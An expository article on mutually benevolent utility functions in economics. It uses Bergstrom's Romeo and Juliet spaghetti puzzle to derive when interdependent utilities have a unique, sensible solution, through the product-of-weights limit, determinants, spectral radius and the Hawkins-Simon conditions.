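# Mutually benevolent utility functions: when they have a solution and what they reduce to

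## Utilities that depend on each other: the equations and the terms

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent, such as a person, household or firm. Usually the number depends only on what that agent gets. Utility functions are mutually benevolent when each agent is better off if the others are better off. Each agent's number then depends partly on the others' numbers, so it is not obvious that the numbers are well defined.

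The economist Theodore Bergstrom presented the difficulty as a puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989). Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Each wears a hedonimeter, an imaginary instrument that measures happiness, on the abdomen under flimsy clothing, so presumably the other can read it. Romeo's reading depends on his spaghetti and on Juliet's happiness, so calculating it requires her reading. But her reading depends in part on his, so neither can be calculated first.

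Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, calls this a "paradoxical simultaneity". A quantity defined partly in terms of itself can still have a definite value. For example, the equation x = 3 + x/2 has exactly one solution, x = 6. Two people's utilities can likewise have definite values even though his happiness depends on hers, which depends on his, and so on without end. Whether they do depends on how strongly each person responds to the other, so we need to write those responses down.

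### The equations

An agent's private payoff, v, is how well the agent does by its own standards, leaving aside any concern for others. For Romeo this is the pleasure of his own dinner. An agent's total utility, U, is the private payoff plus whatever the agent gains or loses from the total utilities of others. The sympathy weight a_ij is the amount by which agent i's total utility rises when agent j's rises by one unit, other things equal. The first subscript marks the agent who has the feeling, and the second marks the agent the feeling is about. A negative weight means ill will.

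With Romeo as agent 1 and Juliet as agent 2, and with sympathy that simply adds to the private payoff, the system is

U_1 = v_1 + a_12 U_2

U_2 = v_2 + a_21 U_1

A consistent solution is a list of total utilities that satisfies every agent's equation. Suppose Romeo's dinner is worth 6 to him, Juliet's is worth 3 to her, and both sympathy weights are one half. Solving the two equations gives total utilities of 10 for Romeo and 8 for Juliet, since 6 plus half of 8 is 10, and 3 plus half of 10 is 8. The private payoffs, 6 and 3, are not a consistent solution, because if Juliet's total were 3, Romeo's would have to be 7.5. For benevolent agents, the solution is sensible as long as the product of the two weights is below one.

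The number of weights grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents have six weights between them and ten agents have ninety, so it pays to collect them in a table, the weight matrix A, with one row for each agent's weights on all the others. The diagonal of the table, where an agent's weight on itself would stand, holds zeros, since the agent's concern for itself is already in its private payoff. The whole system then fits on one line:

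U = v + AU

Here U and v are lists with one entry per agent. Multiplying the list U by the matrix A produces a new list, which holds what each agent receives through sympathy. Moving that term to the left gives (I − A)U = v, where I is the identity matrix, the one that leaves every list as it was. So the matrix I − A leads from total utilities to private payoffs; in the example it takes 10 and 8 back to 6 and 3. Its inverse, where it has one, runs the calculation the other way:

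U = (I − A)^(-1) v

The right-hand side no longer contains any total utilities, so the circular reference is gone. The inverse is also a table of weights, but these weights apply to private payoffs.

### Caring about a payoff and caring about a utility

Some kinds of concern for others don't create a loop. Suppose someone ordering a pizza for two cares how much the other person will like the pizza, but not about anything else in that person's state of mind. The orderer's utility is then v_1 + w v_2 for some weight w. Even if the other person is just as considerate, both utilities follow directly from the private payoffs v_1 and v_2, so there is no system of equations to solve.

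At dinner with a close friend, by contrast, each person usually cares about the other's whole evening, including both the food and the pleasure the other takes in seeing them enjoy themselves. Each is then concerned with the other's total utility, so the two utilities again depend on each other. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) uses both of these settings and calls concern for the other's private payoff "specific altruism" and concern for the other's total utility "general altruism".

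They prefer the general form because they see the private payoff as only a proxy for how well someone is doing. They argue that a person who really wants another to do well has no reason to leave out some of the sources of that person's well-being. They cite Bell and Keeney (2009) for the opposite view, that only private payoffs should enter, because anything else leads to double counting and endless comparisons. The endless comparisons are not a problem when the equations have a solution, but double counting is harder to dismiss. In the example above, one extra unit of pleasure from Romeo's own spaghetti raises his total utility by one and a third units, because part of it comes back to him through Juliet. Whether that extra third is an error or a fair description of affection depends on Romeo and Juliet, not on the algebra. Writing U_2 into Romeo's equation includes the extra third, so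 anyone who finds it spurious should use v_2 instead.

People also care about others in ways that fit neither description. A parent who wants a child to eat vegetables, whether or not the child likes them, cares about the child's consumption and not the child's utility. Economists call this paternalistic. Ray and Vohra (2020) point out in *Games of Love and Hate* that much of the research on envy and status likewise concerns other people's income or wealth. For example, *Perfect and Total Altruism* cites Luttmer's 2005 finding that people tend to value their neighbours' income negatively. That is some evidence of envy, but it does not show that a sympathy weight is negative, since a person may resent a neighbour's salary and still want the neighbour to be happy.

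Economists call concern for another person "non-paternalistic" when it respects that person's own preferences. They apply the word both to functions of other people's private payoffs, as Bergstrom does in the survey, and to functions of their total utilities, as Ray and Vohra do, so a model described as non-paternalistic may or may not contain a loop.

The private payoff also rests on an assumption. For v_2 to exist, Juliet's ranking of dinners for herself must not change with what Romeo eats. If she wants garlic only on evenings when he has had garlic, no number that depends on her plate alone can represent her preferences about her own dinner. Bergstrom states this requirement as weak separability, meaning that changes in other people's consumption do not change a person's preferences about his or her own consumption. Some people also take satisfaction in the act of giving, whatever good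 the gift does. Simon and colleagues distinguish this satisfaction from altruism proper, and in the terms used here it belongs in the giver's private payoff.

### What the numbers presuppose

A sympathy weight of one half means that Romeo gains half a unit of utility whenever Juliet gains one, whatever her starting level. This makes sense only if her utility is cardinal, meaning that the sizes of differences between utility numbers matter, not just their order. If her utility were only ordinal, we could square Juliet's positive utility numbers without losing any information, and the weight would no longer be constant.

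Each weight also depends on the units used for Romeo's and Juliet's happiness. Suppose someone measures Juliet's happiness in units one tenth the size, so that all her numbers grow tenfold. To describe the same two people, Romeo's weight on her must fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and her weight on him must rise from 0.5 to 5. A weight of 5 therefore does not prove great devotion, since it may reflect only the choice of units. The product of the two weights stays at 0.25, which is one reason conditions on such systems tend to involve products of weights around a loop. Moving the zero point of either scale does not require changing the weights. Adding a constant to all of Juliet's numbers shifts Romeo's by a constant as well, and the private payoffs can absorb the shift. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) examines more generally which transformations of an interdependent system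 leave everyone's preferences over allocations unchanged.

So the model needs comparisons between people, and many economists have doubted that such comparisons are possible. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth took it as an axiom that pleasure can be measured, and in the same unit for different beings. He proposed the smallest increment of pleasure a person can notice as that unit, and hoped for greater precision from "improved examinations and hedonimetry". By the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant view among economists was that they should avoid interpersonal comparisons altogether. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, notes that some economists still hold this view, but that many subfields accept comparisons, especially those that evaluate policies by a social welfare function.

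Simon and colleagues use sympathy weights to compare utilities only within each person's own preferences. Romeo's weight is the rate at which he would trade his own payoff for Juliet's utility, and nobody has to certify that it is correct. A planner who adds Romeo's utility to Juliet's to judge what is best for the couple needs a stronger comparison.

Even so, Juliet's private payoff has to be the same quantity whether she or Romeo is weighing it. For the version without a loop, Simon and colleagues use a condition they call midvalue consistency, which requires that if one person regards the step from a small helping to a medium one as equal in value to the step from medium to large, the other person does too. They prove that if each person's preferences have an additive form, both people can use the same pair of private payoff functions exactly when this condition holds. The condition can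 fail even if Romeo loves Juliet a great deal, because he may still misjudge how much a second plate matters to her.

The linear system U = v + AU needs cardinal utilities and a rate of exchange between them. Some work on interdependent preferences assumes less structure. For example, Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, studies a community of agents whose interdependent preferences are only ordinal.

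### How the problem came up

Edgeworth also wrote down the first formula in this line of work, in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics*. He considered two parties to a contract, whose own utilities, excluding sympathy, he called P and Π. He supposed that in a calm moment the first party might aim to maximise P + λΠ, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", and the second might aim to maximise Π + μP. Neither formula is circular, because each party gives weight only to the other's own utility. Edgeworth asked how the range of bargains open to the two would change as the coefficients grew.

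In 1974, Gary Becker asked how a benevolent member affects the behavior of a family whose other members may be selfish. Friedman retells the best-known case in *The Economics of Altruism*. A rotten kid would enjoy kicking his little sister, and a parent who cares about both children adjusts spending on each according to how happy they are. The question is whether the boy still has a reason to kick her. Concern runs only from parent to children in this story, so again the utilities don't depend on each other in a circle, although Bergstrom lists Becker's paper among those that dealt with untangling family members' utilities.

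David Pearce studied this circular dependence in 1983. According to Ray and Vohra, he asked when a system of mutually sympathetic utilities reduces to ordinary utilities over what people do or consume, and whether the result still reflects the original feelings. *Making sense of two-sided altruism* (Kimball 1987) studies families over time. If every generation cares about the utility of its parents and children, the system has infinitely many equations, and it is not immediately clear what any one generation wants for the others.

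Bergstrom's 1989 puzzle is one of a group of papers on the odd things that can happen between people who love each other very much. His 1999 article asked more generally when a system of interdependent utilities determines a unique utility function for each person over allocations. Since then, Ray and Vohra have asked how such agents fare when each chooses an action independently. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) ask how people's conduct towards others relates to the "egocentric" preferences they would act on in isolation, which is close to asking how to get from private payoffs to total utilities.

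For any given set of equations, we need to check whether a consistent solution exists, whether it is unique, and whether it makes sense. In an example Ray and Vohra take from Pearce, two people each have a private payoff of 1 and a sympathy weight of 1. No solution exists, because each person would have to be exactly one unit happier than the other. When sympathy is not additive, there may be more than one solution. The same two people in the same circumstances may be consistently happy together or consistently unhappy together, and the equations don't determine which. A unique solution may still make no sense. If both weights are 2 and both private payoffs are 3, the only solution gives each person a total utility of −3, and raising either person's private payoff lowers both people's total utility.

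## Two agents: the solution and the limit on their weights

In *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, neither Romeo nor Juliet can work out a happiness reading until the other has one. Solving their two equations together removes the need for either to go first. With only two agents we can write a for Romeo's weight on Juliet and b for her weight on him:

U_1 = v_1 + a U_2

U_2 = v_2 + b U_1

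Juliet's equation expresses U_2 in terms of U_1, so we can put its right-hand side into Romeo's equation in place of U_2:

U_1 = v_1 + a(v_2 + b U_1)

Multiplying out the bracket gives

U_1 = v_1 + a v_2 + ab U_1

Juliet's total utility has dropped out. The term ab U_1 is the part of Romeo's happiness that comes back to him through her: she feels b times his happiness, and he feels a times that. Subtracting it from both sides leaves

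(1 − ab) U_1 = v_1 + a v_2

If ab is not 1, we can divide:

U_1 = (v_1 + a v_2) / (1 − ab)

The same steps starting from Juliet's equation give

U_2 = (v_2 + b v_1) / (1 − ab)

Every pair of weights, including negative ones, has exactly one consistent solution unless ab = 1. In that case the formulas divide by zero. The table applies the formulas to a dinner worth 10 to Romeo and a dinner worth 4 to Juliet.

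| Romeo's weight a | Juliet's weight b | Product ab | Romeo's total U_1 | Juliet's total U_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no solution | no solution |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 55 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 3.6 | −3.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 10.7 | −1.3 |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | −0.7 | 5.3 |

### Approaching the limit and passing it

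Raising both weights from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the totals more than fourfold, although the dinners stay the same. An extra unit of pleasure from Romeo's own dinner raises his total utility by 1/(1 − ab), which is about 5.3 units when both weights are 0.9. When both are 0.99, the increase is about 50 units, and the totals are roughly 701 and 699. At 1.01, the totals are roughly −699 and −701. This change of 0.02 in the weights moves each total by about 1,400 units and reverses its sign, so estimating such weights from behavior would require great precision near the limit.

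With both weights at 2, the solution is (−6, −8), which satisfies the equations because 10 + 2(−8) = −6 and 4 + 2(−6) = −8. If Romeo's dinner improves from 10 to 13, the only solution becomes (−7, −10), which is worse for both of them. Improving Juliet's dinner from 4 to 7 instead gives (−8, −9), which is also worse for both.

The arithmetic is consistent because each person's loss accounts for the other's. Juliet is 2 units less happy because Romeo is 1 unit less happy. Her loss lowers his happiness by 4 units and his food raises it by 3, which leaves him 1 unit less happy. Nothing in the story explains why he first became less happy.

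A graph shows why a solution can be unique and still make no sense. If Romeo's total utility is on the horizontal axis and Juliet's is on the vertical axis, each equation is a straight line, and two straight lines that aren't parallel cross exactly once. When both weights are 0.5, Juliet's line has slope 0.5 and Romeo's has slope 2, and they cross at (16, 12). When both weights are 2, Juliet's line has slope 2 and Romeo's has slope 0.5, and they cross at (−6, −8). A better dinner for Juliet raises her line, which moves the crossing point up and to the right if her line is the flatter one, and down and to the left if it is the steeper one. The solution is unique whenever the slopes differ, but whether it makes sense also depends on which line is steeper.

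Ray and Vohra call a solution of this kind "absurd" and quote David Pearce's 1983 objection that it makes two people who enjoy their own consumption and sympathize with each other happier when either consumes less. Pearce added that no plausible adjustment process leads to such a result, since cutting one person's consumption would set off a downward spiral. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, finds the same problem with payoffs of 1 and weights of 2, where the solution is −1 for each player. He calls this "unreasonable" and defines utility as the limit of repeated rounds of reaction, a limit that does not exist in this case.

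The algebra works the same way whether ab is below or above 1, so the objection to values above 1 comes from what we want the weights to describe. We introduced a positive weight to mean that one person's good fortune is good news for the other. When ab is above 1, the only numbers that satisfy the equations no longer fit that description. If we find that two real people have weights of 2 and 2, we should therefore doubt the linear equations or the measurement before concluding that both people would be happier if they were hungry.

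### Why the limit falls on the product

With a = 3 and b = 0.2, the solution is (55, 15), and both gain when either dinner improves, even though Romeo's weight is larger than either of the weights that caused trouble above. One unit of happiness in Romeo adds 0.2 to Juliet's, which adds three times that, or 0.6, back to his. Because the amount that comes back is smaller than the original, a finite total can satisfy both equations. Romeo's weight can be as large as we like, provided that Juliet's is below 1/a.

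If Juliet does not care about Romeo, b is zero. His total utility is then v_1 + a v_2 and hers is v_2, so a solution exists however large a is. Seglow, in *Altruism*, describes Becker's view that marriage tends to match altruistic people with self-interested spouses who prefer to benefit from their altruism. For such couples, the product ab would be near zero however devoted the altruistic spouse was.

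There is also exactly one solution when one agent loves the other and is hated in return, whatever the strength of their feelings, because ab is negative and 1 − ab is then always greater than 1. Suppose Romeo's weight on Juliet is 2 and her weight on him is −2. In the solution, an extra unit of pleasure from his own food raises his total utility by only 0.2. His good mood annoys her and lowers her total utility by 0.4, and her unhappiness takes 0.8 off his original gain of 1. Stronger feelings could never cancel the whole gain.

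The limit also applies to two people who hate each other, because the product of two negative weights is positive. With both weights at −0.5, a better dinner for Romeo raises his total utility and lowers Juliet's, as we'd expect of enemies, but with both at −2 it lowers his and raises hers. Bergstrom notes in his survey that Matzkin and Streufert (1991) constructed an example in which "supermalevolence" leads to paradoxes similar to those of excessive love.

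In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) use the condition ab < 1 for two people, whether their feelings are positive or negative. They call this condition moderate reciprocal affection. It allows strong feelings, but limits their combined strength when both people love or both hate each other.

They also point out that Ray and Vohra's framework excludes some pairs that meet this condition, because it requires the system to be bounded. In a bounded system, if we put sufficiently large total utilities into the right-hand sides of the equations, the largest absolute value that comes out is smaller than the largest that went in. The weights 3 and 0.2 fail this test. If we put in 0 for Romeo and 100 for Juliet, Romeo's equation returns 310, and larger inputs fail in the same way.

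For this couple, however, the failure depends on the units. If we measure Juliet's happiness in units a quarter of the size, Romeo's weight on her falls to 0.75 and her weight on him rises to 0.8. The same two people now pass the test, because each equation shrinks any sufficiently large number. This works whenever ab lies between −1 and 1, since we can then choose units that make both weights smaller than 1 in size. It does not work for the weights 2 and −2, because their product stays at −4, so making one smaller makes the other larger. The two conditions therefore differ for strong love met by strong hatred, whatever units we use. The equations then have one solution, with the expected signs, but repeated rounds of reaction would swing more and more widely and never settle on it.

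### When the product is exactly one

If ab = 1, the term ab U_1 equals U_1 and cancels the U_1 on the left. What remains is

0 = v_1 + a v_2

This equation contains no total utilities, so whether it holds depends only on the weights and the payoffs from the dinners. With weights of 1 and payoffs of 10 and 4, it becomes 0 = 14, so there is no solution. Romeo would have to be 10 units happier than Juliet while she was 4 units happier than him. Pearce's example, with payoffs of 1 and weights of 1, fails in the same way because it gives 0 = 2. Unequal weights can fail too, since weights of 2 and 0.5 give 0 = 18 for our two dinners.

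The payoffs can also cancel. Suppose Juliet's dinner is worth −10 to her, while Romeo's is still worth 10 to him and both weights are 1. Both equations then require Romeo to be 10 units happier than Juliet. Totals of 10 for him and 0 for her satisfy them, but so do 110 and 100, or −90 and −100, and the equations give no reason to choose among them. On the graph, the two lines coincide. For benevolent people this can happen only if at least one payoff is negative or both are zero. For two people who hate each other with weights of −1, it happens whenever their payoffs are equal. If both dinners are worth 5, any two totals that add up to 5 satisfy both equations.

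A product of exactly 1 would be a coincidence in real life. The case matters mainly because it separates the sensible solutions from the reversed ones.

### What Romeo and Juliet would quarrel about

The limit also restricts the kinds of disagreement two people can have. Suppose Romeo and Juliet have 14 portions of spaghetti, each worth one unit to whoever eats it, and one of them must get 10 and the other 4. If both weights are 0.5, the person with the larger helping has a total utility of 16 and the other has 12, so each wants the larger helping. If Romeo's weight is 3 and Juliet's is 0.2, giving Juliet the larger helping raises his total from 55 to 85 and hers from 15 to 27, so they agree that she should have it.

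If ab is below 1, Romeo and Juliet can't each want the other to have the larger helping. Romeo wants Juliet to have it only if a portion on her plate counts for more with him than a portion on his own, which means a is greater than 1. Juliet wants Romeo to have it only if b is greater than 1. Both conditions together would make ab greater than 1. The result holds even if a portion is worth more to one of them than to the other, because the difference cancels when we multiply the two conditions.

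Bergstrom calls two people "super-benevolent" if the product of their weights is above the limit of 1. In his survey, he writes that when two such people disagree at any Pareto optimal allocation, one from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, each wants the other to have the better part. He credits the result to his work from 1971 and 1989.

Suppose again that both weights are 2. If Romeo eats 10 portions and Juliet eats 4, their totals are −6 and −8. If they swap plates, their totals are −8 and −6, so each asks for the larger helping. Every portion now makes both of them less happy, and a portion on Juliet's plate lowers Romeo's total twice as much as one on his own. He therefore asks for more to spare her the worse share, although it looks like greed. If they could throw the food away, both would, because empty plates give totals of zero.

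Seglow remarks that two altruists married to each other would suffer from an "after you" problem, in which each insists that the other go first. The linear equations for total utilities cannot produce this problem over something that both people are better off for having. Below the limit on their weights, at most one of them would give it up, and above the limit, if both are benevolent, it becomes a burden to both.

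Concern for the other person's private payoff alone can make each person prefer the smaller helping. If Romeo's utility is v_1 + 2v_2 and Juliet's is v_2 + 2v_1, each gets 24 from having the smaller helping and 18 from having the larger one. There is no loop here and no limit on the weights. A couple who keep offering each other the last portion may care a great deal about each other's dinner, or may just be polite, but their behavior isn't evidence that the product of their sympathy weights is above 1.

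### Agents with no payoff of their own

Every example so far has had some spaghetti in it. Suppose instead that Romeo wants nothing except Juliet's happiness, and Juliet wants nothing except his. Both private payoffs are then zero whatever happens, and the equations become

U_1 = a U_2

U_2 = b U_1

If ab is not 1, the only solution is zero utility for both. Their utilities are zero whether they eat well or starve, so they are indifferent to everything. If ab = 1, there are infinitely many solutions. When both weights are 1, any two equal utilities satisfy the equations, so the equations don't determine how happy the couple are or whether anything could make them happier.

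One private payoff is enough to change this, because a perfect altruist can have definite preferences as long as someone else wants something. If Juliet's dinner is worth 4 to her, Romeo still wants nothing for himself, and both weights are 0.5, then his total utility is about 2.7 and hers is about 5.3. Both now prefer that she eat well.

Jamison shows that private payoffs can also drop out when the equations are written carelessly. Each person's utility has to be a weighted average of their own private payoff and the other person's utility. If Romeo's utility is instead an average of itself and Juliet's, with some weight on each, the two utilities must be equal. If Juliet cares only about her own dinner and it is worth 4 to her, Romeo's utility is also 4, whether his own dinner is worth 10 to him or nothing.

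Philosophers and economists have made related claims in words. In *Selfishness and Altruism*, Elster (1989) rejects the view that people always act from self-interest, but distinguishes this view from the idea that self-interest has "a certain methodological priority". The equations suggest one way to understand such a priority: people need some private payoffs before there is anything to sympathize with. Seglow makes the stronger claim that a world made up entirely of perfect altruists, who gain utility only through seeing others succeed in their goals, is "a logical impossibility", because nobody in it would have preferences of their own for the others to care about.

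The algebra supports a weaker conclusion than Seglow's. Two perfect altruists with weights of 0.5 have a consistent solution, but it gives both of them a utility of zero in every circumstance, so neither has a reason to prefer one outcome to another. The argument also doesn't show that anyone has to be selfish. A private payoff could come from finishing a proof or keeping a promise, and if Juliet cares about either, Romeo has something to want for her.

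Seglow illustrates his claim with two altruists on a bus who each insist that the other take the last seat. They would have nothing to argue about unless sitting down were good for at least one of them. One could reply that a seat is good for a tired passenger even if that passenger gives no weight to his or her own comfort, so each may care only about the other's. If the passengers are Romeo and Juliet, his utility is then v_2 and hers is v_1, both are well defined, and a world of perfect altruists is possible after all. The reply works if comfort is good for people who do not want it for themselves. If a person's good consists only in getting what he or she wants, two passengers who each want only the other's good have nothing to care about.

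## Many agents: the conditions for a unique and sensible solution

Two benevolent agents have a unique and sensible solution exactly when the product of their weights is below 1. With three agents, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose Juliet's Nurse joins her and Romeo for dinner, each of the three gives each of the others a weight of 0.6, and each dinner is worth 1 to the person who eats it. The product for every pair is 0.36, well below 1, and any two of them dining alone would each have a total utility of 2.5. When all three dine together, each total has to equal 1 plus 0.6 times the sum of the other two, and the only solution is −5 for everyone. If the Nurse's dinner improves by one unit, her own total falls by 1.25, and Romeo's and Juliet's each fall by 1.875. Two agents with equal weights get a reversed solution like this only when those weights are above 1.

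### Uniqueness and sense

The equations U = v + AU have exactly one solution for every list of private payoffs if the determinant of I − A is not zero. The determinant is a single number that we can calculate from a square table, and it is zero exactly when the table has no inverse. For two agents it is 1 − ab. For three agents it is

det(I − A) = 1 − (a_12 a_21 + a_13 a_31 + a_23 a_32) − (a_12 a_23 a_31 + a_13 a_32 a_21)

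The first bracket contains the loops between pairs, and the second contains the two loops through all three agents, one in each direction. For the dinner party, the pairs contribute 1.08 and the longer loops contribute 0.432, so the determinant is 1 − 1.08 − 0.432 = −0.512. Testing each pair separately misses the longer loops and the fact that each person belongs to two pairs.

Since the determinant, −0.512, is not zero, the solution is unique. For the solution to be sensible, the inverse of I − A must also have no negative entries. The entry in row i and column j of the inverse is the change in agent i's total utility when agent j's private payoff rises by one unit. If all the weights are positive or zero, a negative entry means that one agent's gain lowers the total utility of an agent who wishes nobody harm.

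For a benevolent couple, the solution makes sense exactly when the determinant is positive, but for larger groups a positive determinant is not enough. Suppose Beatrice and Benedick are dining at another table, neither couple cares about the other, and within each couple both weights are 2. Each couple's determinant is −3, and the determinant for all four people is the product of these, which is 9 because the negative signs cancel. Yet a better dinner for anyone still makes both members of that couple less happy.

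### Three tests for benevolent agents

When no weight is negative, three standard tests show whether the solution is unique and sensible, and they always give the same result.

One way is to follow a small change in everyone's happiness as people react to each other's changes, then to those reactions, and so on. Each round multiplies the list of changes by A. An eigenvalue of A is a number by which A multiplies some list while keeping its proportions the same. At the dinner party, a rise of 1 for everybody produces a further rise of 1.2 for everybody, so 1.2 is an eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and in the long run the reactions grow or shrink by this factor per round. The solution is unique and sensible exactly when the spectral radius is below 1. For a benevolent couple the spectral radius is √(ab), so this is the condition we already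 know, ab < 1.

The spectral radius plays a similar role in the theory of public goods. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes agents who each take a costly action that benefits others. Its matrix compares what each agent gains from the others' actions with what its own action costs. If all the actions are positive, they are Pareto efficient exactly when the spectral radius is 1. If it is above 1, one agent can do a little more, the others can pass on part of the benefit by doing more themselves, and everyone can end up better off. Sympathy weights, however, are fixed, so when their spectral radius is above 1, the equations have no sensible solution.

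The Hawkins-Simon condition requires a positive determinant for every subgroup as well as for the whole group. To find a subgroup's determinant, we delete everyone else's rows and columns from I − A, which amounts to holding the outsiders' happiness fixed. These determinants, including that of the whole table, are called principal minors. The two couples fail the condition because each couple's determinant is −3. At the dinner party, every pair has a determinant of 0.64, but the three people together fail. David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published the condition in 1949 for input-output economics. There, A records how much of each industry's product other industries use up, and the question is whether the economy can produce a surplus of every good.

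Ten people form 1,023 subgroups, but if nobody bears ill will, we need to check only ten of the determinants. We can put the people in any order and check the determinant for the first person, then for the first two, and so on up to the whole group.

The third test uses only addition. If each agent's weights on all the others add up to less than 1, the group passes. Mathematicians then say that I − A has a dominant diagonal, because the 1 on the diagonal of each row outweighs everything else in the row. These sums depend on the units in which we measure each person's happiness, so a group also passes if some choice of units brings every sum below 1. In symbols, there must be positive numbers h_1, h_2 and so on, one for each agent, such that

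h_i > a_i1 h_1 + a_i2 h_2 + … + a_in h_n for every agent i

No choice of units makes the dinner party example satisfy the condition. The person with the smallest h would need it to exceed 0.6 times the sum of two values that are at least as large. This is impossible, because 0.6 times that sum is at least 1.2 times the smallest h.

### Why the tests agree

Suppose that, in some choice of units, each person's weights add up to at most 0.9. If nobody's happiness changes by more than 1 in one round of reactions, nobody's changes by more than 0.9 in the next round or 0.81 in the one after that. The reactions die away, so the spectral radius of A is below 1, and the sum over all rounds, I + A + A² + …, is the inverse of I − A. The weights in A are non-negative, so every entry of the inverse is too.

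The converse also holds. If the inverse has no negative entries, we can choose units in which everyone's weights add up to less than 1. To find these units, we give everyone a dinner worth 1 and calculate the total utilities. Each total is positive and is 1 more than what the agent receives through sympathy, so the totals can serve as the unit sizes h_i.

The Hawkins-Simon condition comes from solving the equations by substitution. At the dinner party, suppose the Nurse's happiness rises by 1. Romeo and Juliet each gain 0.6 directly, and their responses to each other's happiness bring each gain to 1.5. The Nurse gives each of these gains a weight of 0.6, so 1.8 units come back to her. To find her total utility, we divide by 1 − 1.8, which is −0.8.

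That number is also the determinant for all three people divided by the determinant for Romeo and Juliet, −0.512/0.64. For a group of any size, the number we divide by at each step of the substitution is the determinant for the agents dealt with so far divided by the determinant for one agent fewer. If all these determinants are positive, the calculation involves only adding, multiplying and dividing nonnegative numbers, so the inverse has no negative entries.

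A benevolent group that passes therefore still passes if somebody leaves or if somebody's sympathy weakens. Adding benevolent friends to a couple whose weights are too high produces a group that also fails, because the couple is still one of its subgroups.

### Groups, rings and chains

How large the weights can be depends on who cares about whom. Suppose there are n agents and each gives each of the others the same weight w. Each agent's weights then add up to (n − 1)w, and this is also the spectral radius, so the group passes exactly when

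w < 1/(n − 1)

If ten people have equal private payoffs and each puts a weight of 0.1 on every other person's total utility, each person's total utility is ten times their payoff. If an eleventh person joins on the same terms, there is no solution unless all the payoffs are zero. With twelve people, each total is −10 times the payoff. For a sensible solution, each weight has to be below 0.01 in a group of 101 people, and below one fifty-millionth in a country of 50 million.

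The bound applies only when people care equally about everyone's total utility. In that case, their concern for each person has to become weaker as the number of people grows. Someone in a large group can still give high weights to a few friends, provided that the loops among them aren't too strong.

In some situations the weights get smaller as the number of agents grows. Ray and Vohra give an example with firms, based on a 1989 model of industrialization by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny. Each of n firms makes a different good, and consumers divide their income equally among the goods. That income consists of wages and the firms' profits, so one firm's profit raises spending on every other firm's good. Suppose all the firms have industrialized and each keeps a fraction s of its revenue as profit, before paying a fixed cost. Solving for one firm's profit in terms of the others' gives a weight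 of s/(n − s) on each of them. This is below the limit of 1/(n − 1) whenever s is below 1, for any number of firms. With four firms and s equal to one half, the weight is 1/7 and the limit is 1/3. The weight falls as n grows because each firm receives only 1/n of any extra spending.

In a ring, each agent cares only about the next, and the last cares about the first. Suppose Romeo cares about Juliet with a weight of 4, Juliet cares about the Nurse with a weight of 0.5, and the Nurse cares about Romeo with a weight of 0.4. The only loop passes through all three, so the determinant is 1 minus the product of the weights, or 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If every dinner is worth 1, the totals are 35 for Romeo, 8.5 for Juliet and 15 for the Nurse. The ring passes the dominant diagonal test despite Romeo's weight of 4, because using these three totals as the units changes the weights to about 0.97, 0.88 and 0.93,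 all below 1.

In a ring of any length, only the product of the weights matters. Ten people in a ring can each have a weight of 0.99 on the next person, while ten people who all care about each other equally must keep every weight below 0.11. If one person in the ring cares about nobody, the product is zero and the other weights can be as large as we like.

Without that last link, the ring becomes a chain. Suppose a grandmother cares about her daughter with a weight of 5, the daughter cares about her own child with a weight of 5, and the child cares about neither of them. If each has a private payoff of 1, the child's total utility is 1, the daughter's is 6 and the grandmother's is 31. We can calculate these in order, starting with the child, so the weights need no bound. In any finite group without loops, all the determinants are 1 and the spectral radius is zero. Ray and Vohra note that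 a network without loops has exactly one solution if the payoff functions are bounded, because we can solve it recursively.

Most groups contain some loops and some unreturned feelings. Heifetz and colleagues give an example with three people, in which the first and third care about each other and the second cares about the first. The second person's weight on the first is not part of any loop, so it can take any value. Only the product of the other two weights has to be below 1.

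The same method works for any finite group. We divide the group into clusters within which we can get from any member to any other by following who cares about whom. Each cluster has to pass the tests by itself. Feelings that lead from one cluster to another are never returned, even indirectly, so they can be as strong as we like. For example, if two families are connected only by an uncle who cares about both, and neither family cares about him, each family passes or fails separately.

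### Bergstrom's results and changes of scale

Bergstrom (1999) shows that we can study well-behaved systems of interdependent utilities with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. Ray and Vohra list this article, with earlier work by Pearce and by Hori and Kanaya, as a source of "Hawkins-Simon-like conditions" that rule out both runaway utilities and multiple solutions. They call a system coherent if it is bounded and always has exactly one solution. They also require every subgroup to be coherent when outsiders' utilities are held fixed, which is similar to how principal minors test subgroups.

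*Non‐paternalistic Altruism and Utility Interdependence* (Hori 2001) gives conditions for the existence of non-paternalistically altruistic utility functions and completely characterizes those that can arise from such systems.

As for the transformations that leave everyone's preferences over allocations unchanged, which Bergstrom also identifies, we can derive a large family of them directly. Suppose Romeo and Juliet's weights are both 0.5, their totals are always positive, and we decide to report the square of Juliet's total utility, W = U_2². To describe the same two people, we have to rewrite both equations:

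U_1 = v_1 + 0.5 √W

W = (v_2 + 0.5 U_1)²

Romeo's utility is unchanged, and Juliet's new utility is higher exactly when her old one was, so both rank all allocations as before. Any increasing function would work in place of the square, as long as we undo it wherever Juliet's utility appears in somebody else's equation. If we changed only her equation and left Romeo's as v_1 + 0.5 W, he would care about the square of her happiness, and his preferences would generally be different. A system that looks nonlinear may therefore be a linear one with utilities measured on different scales.

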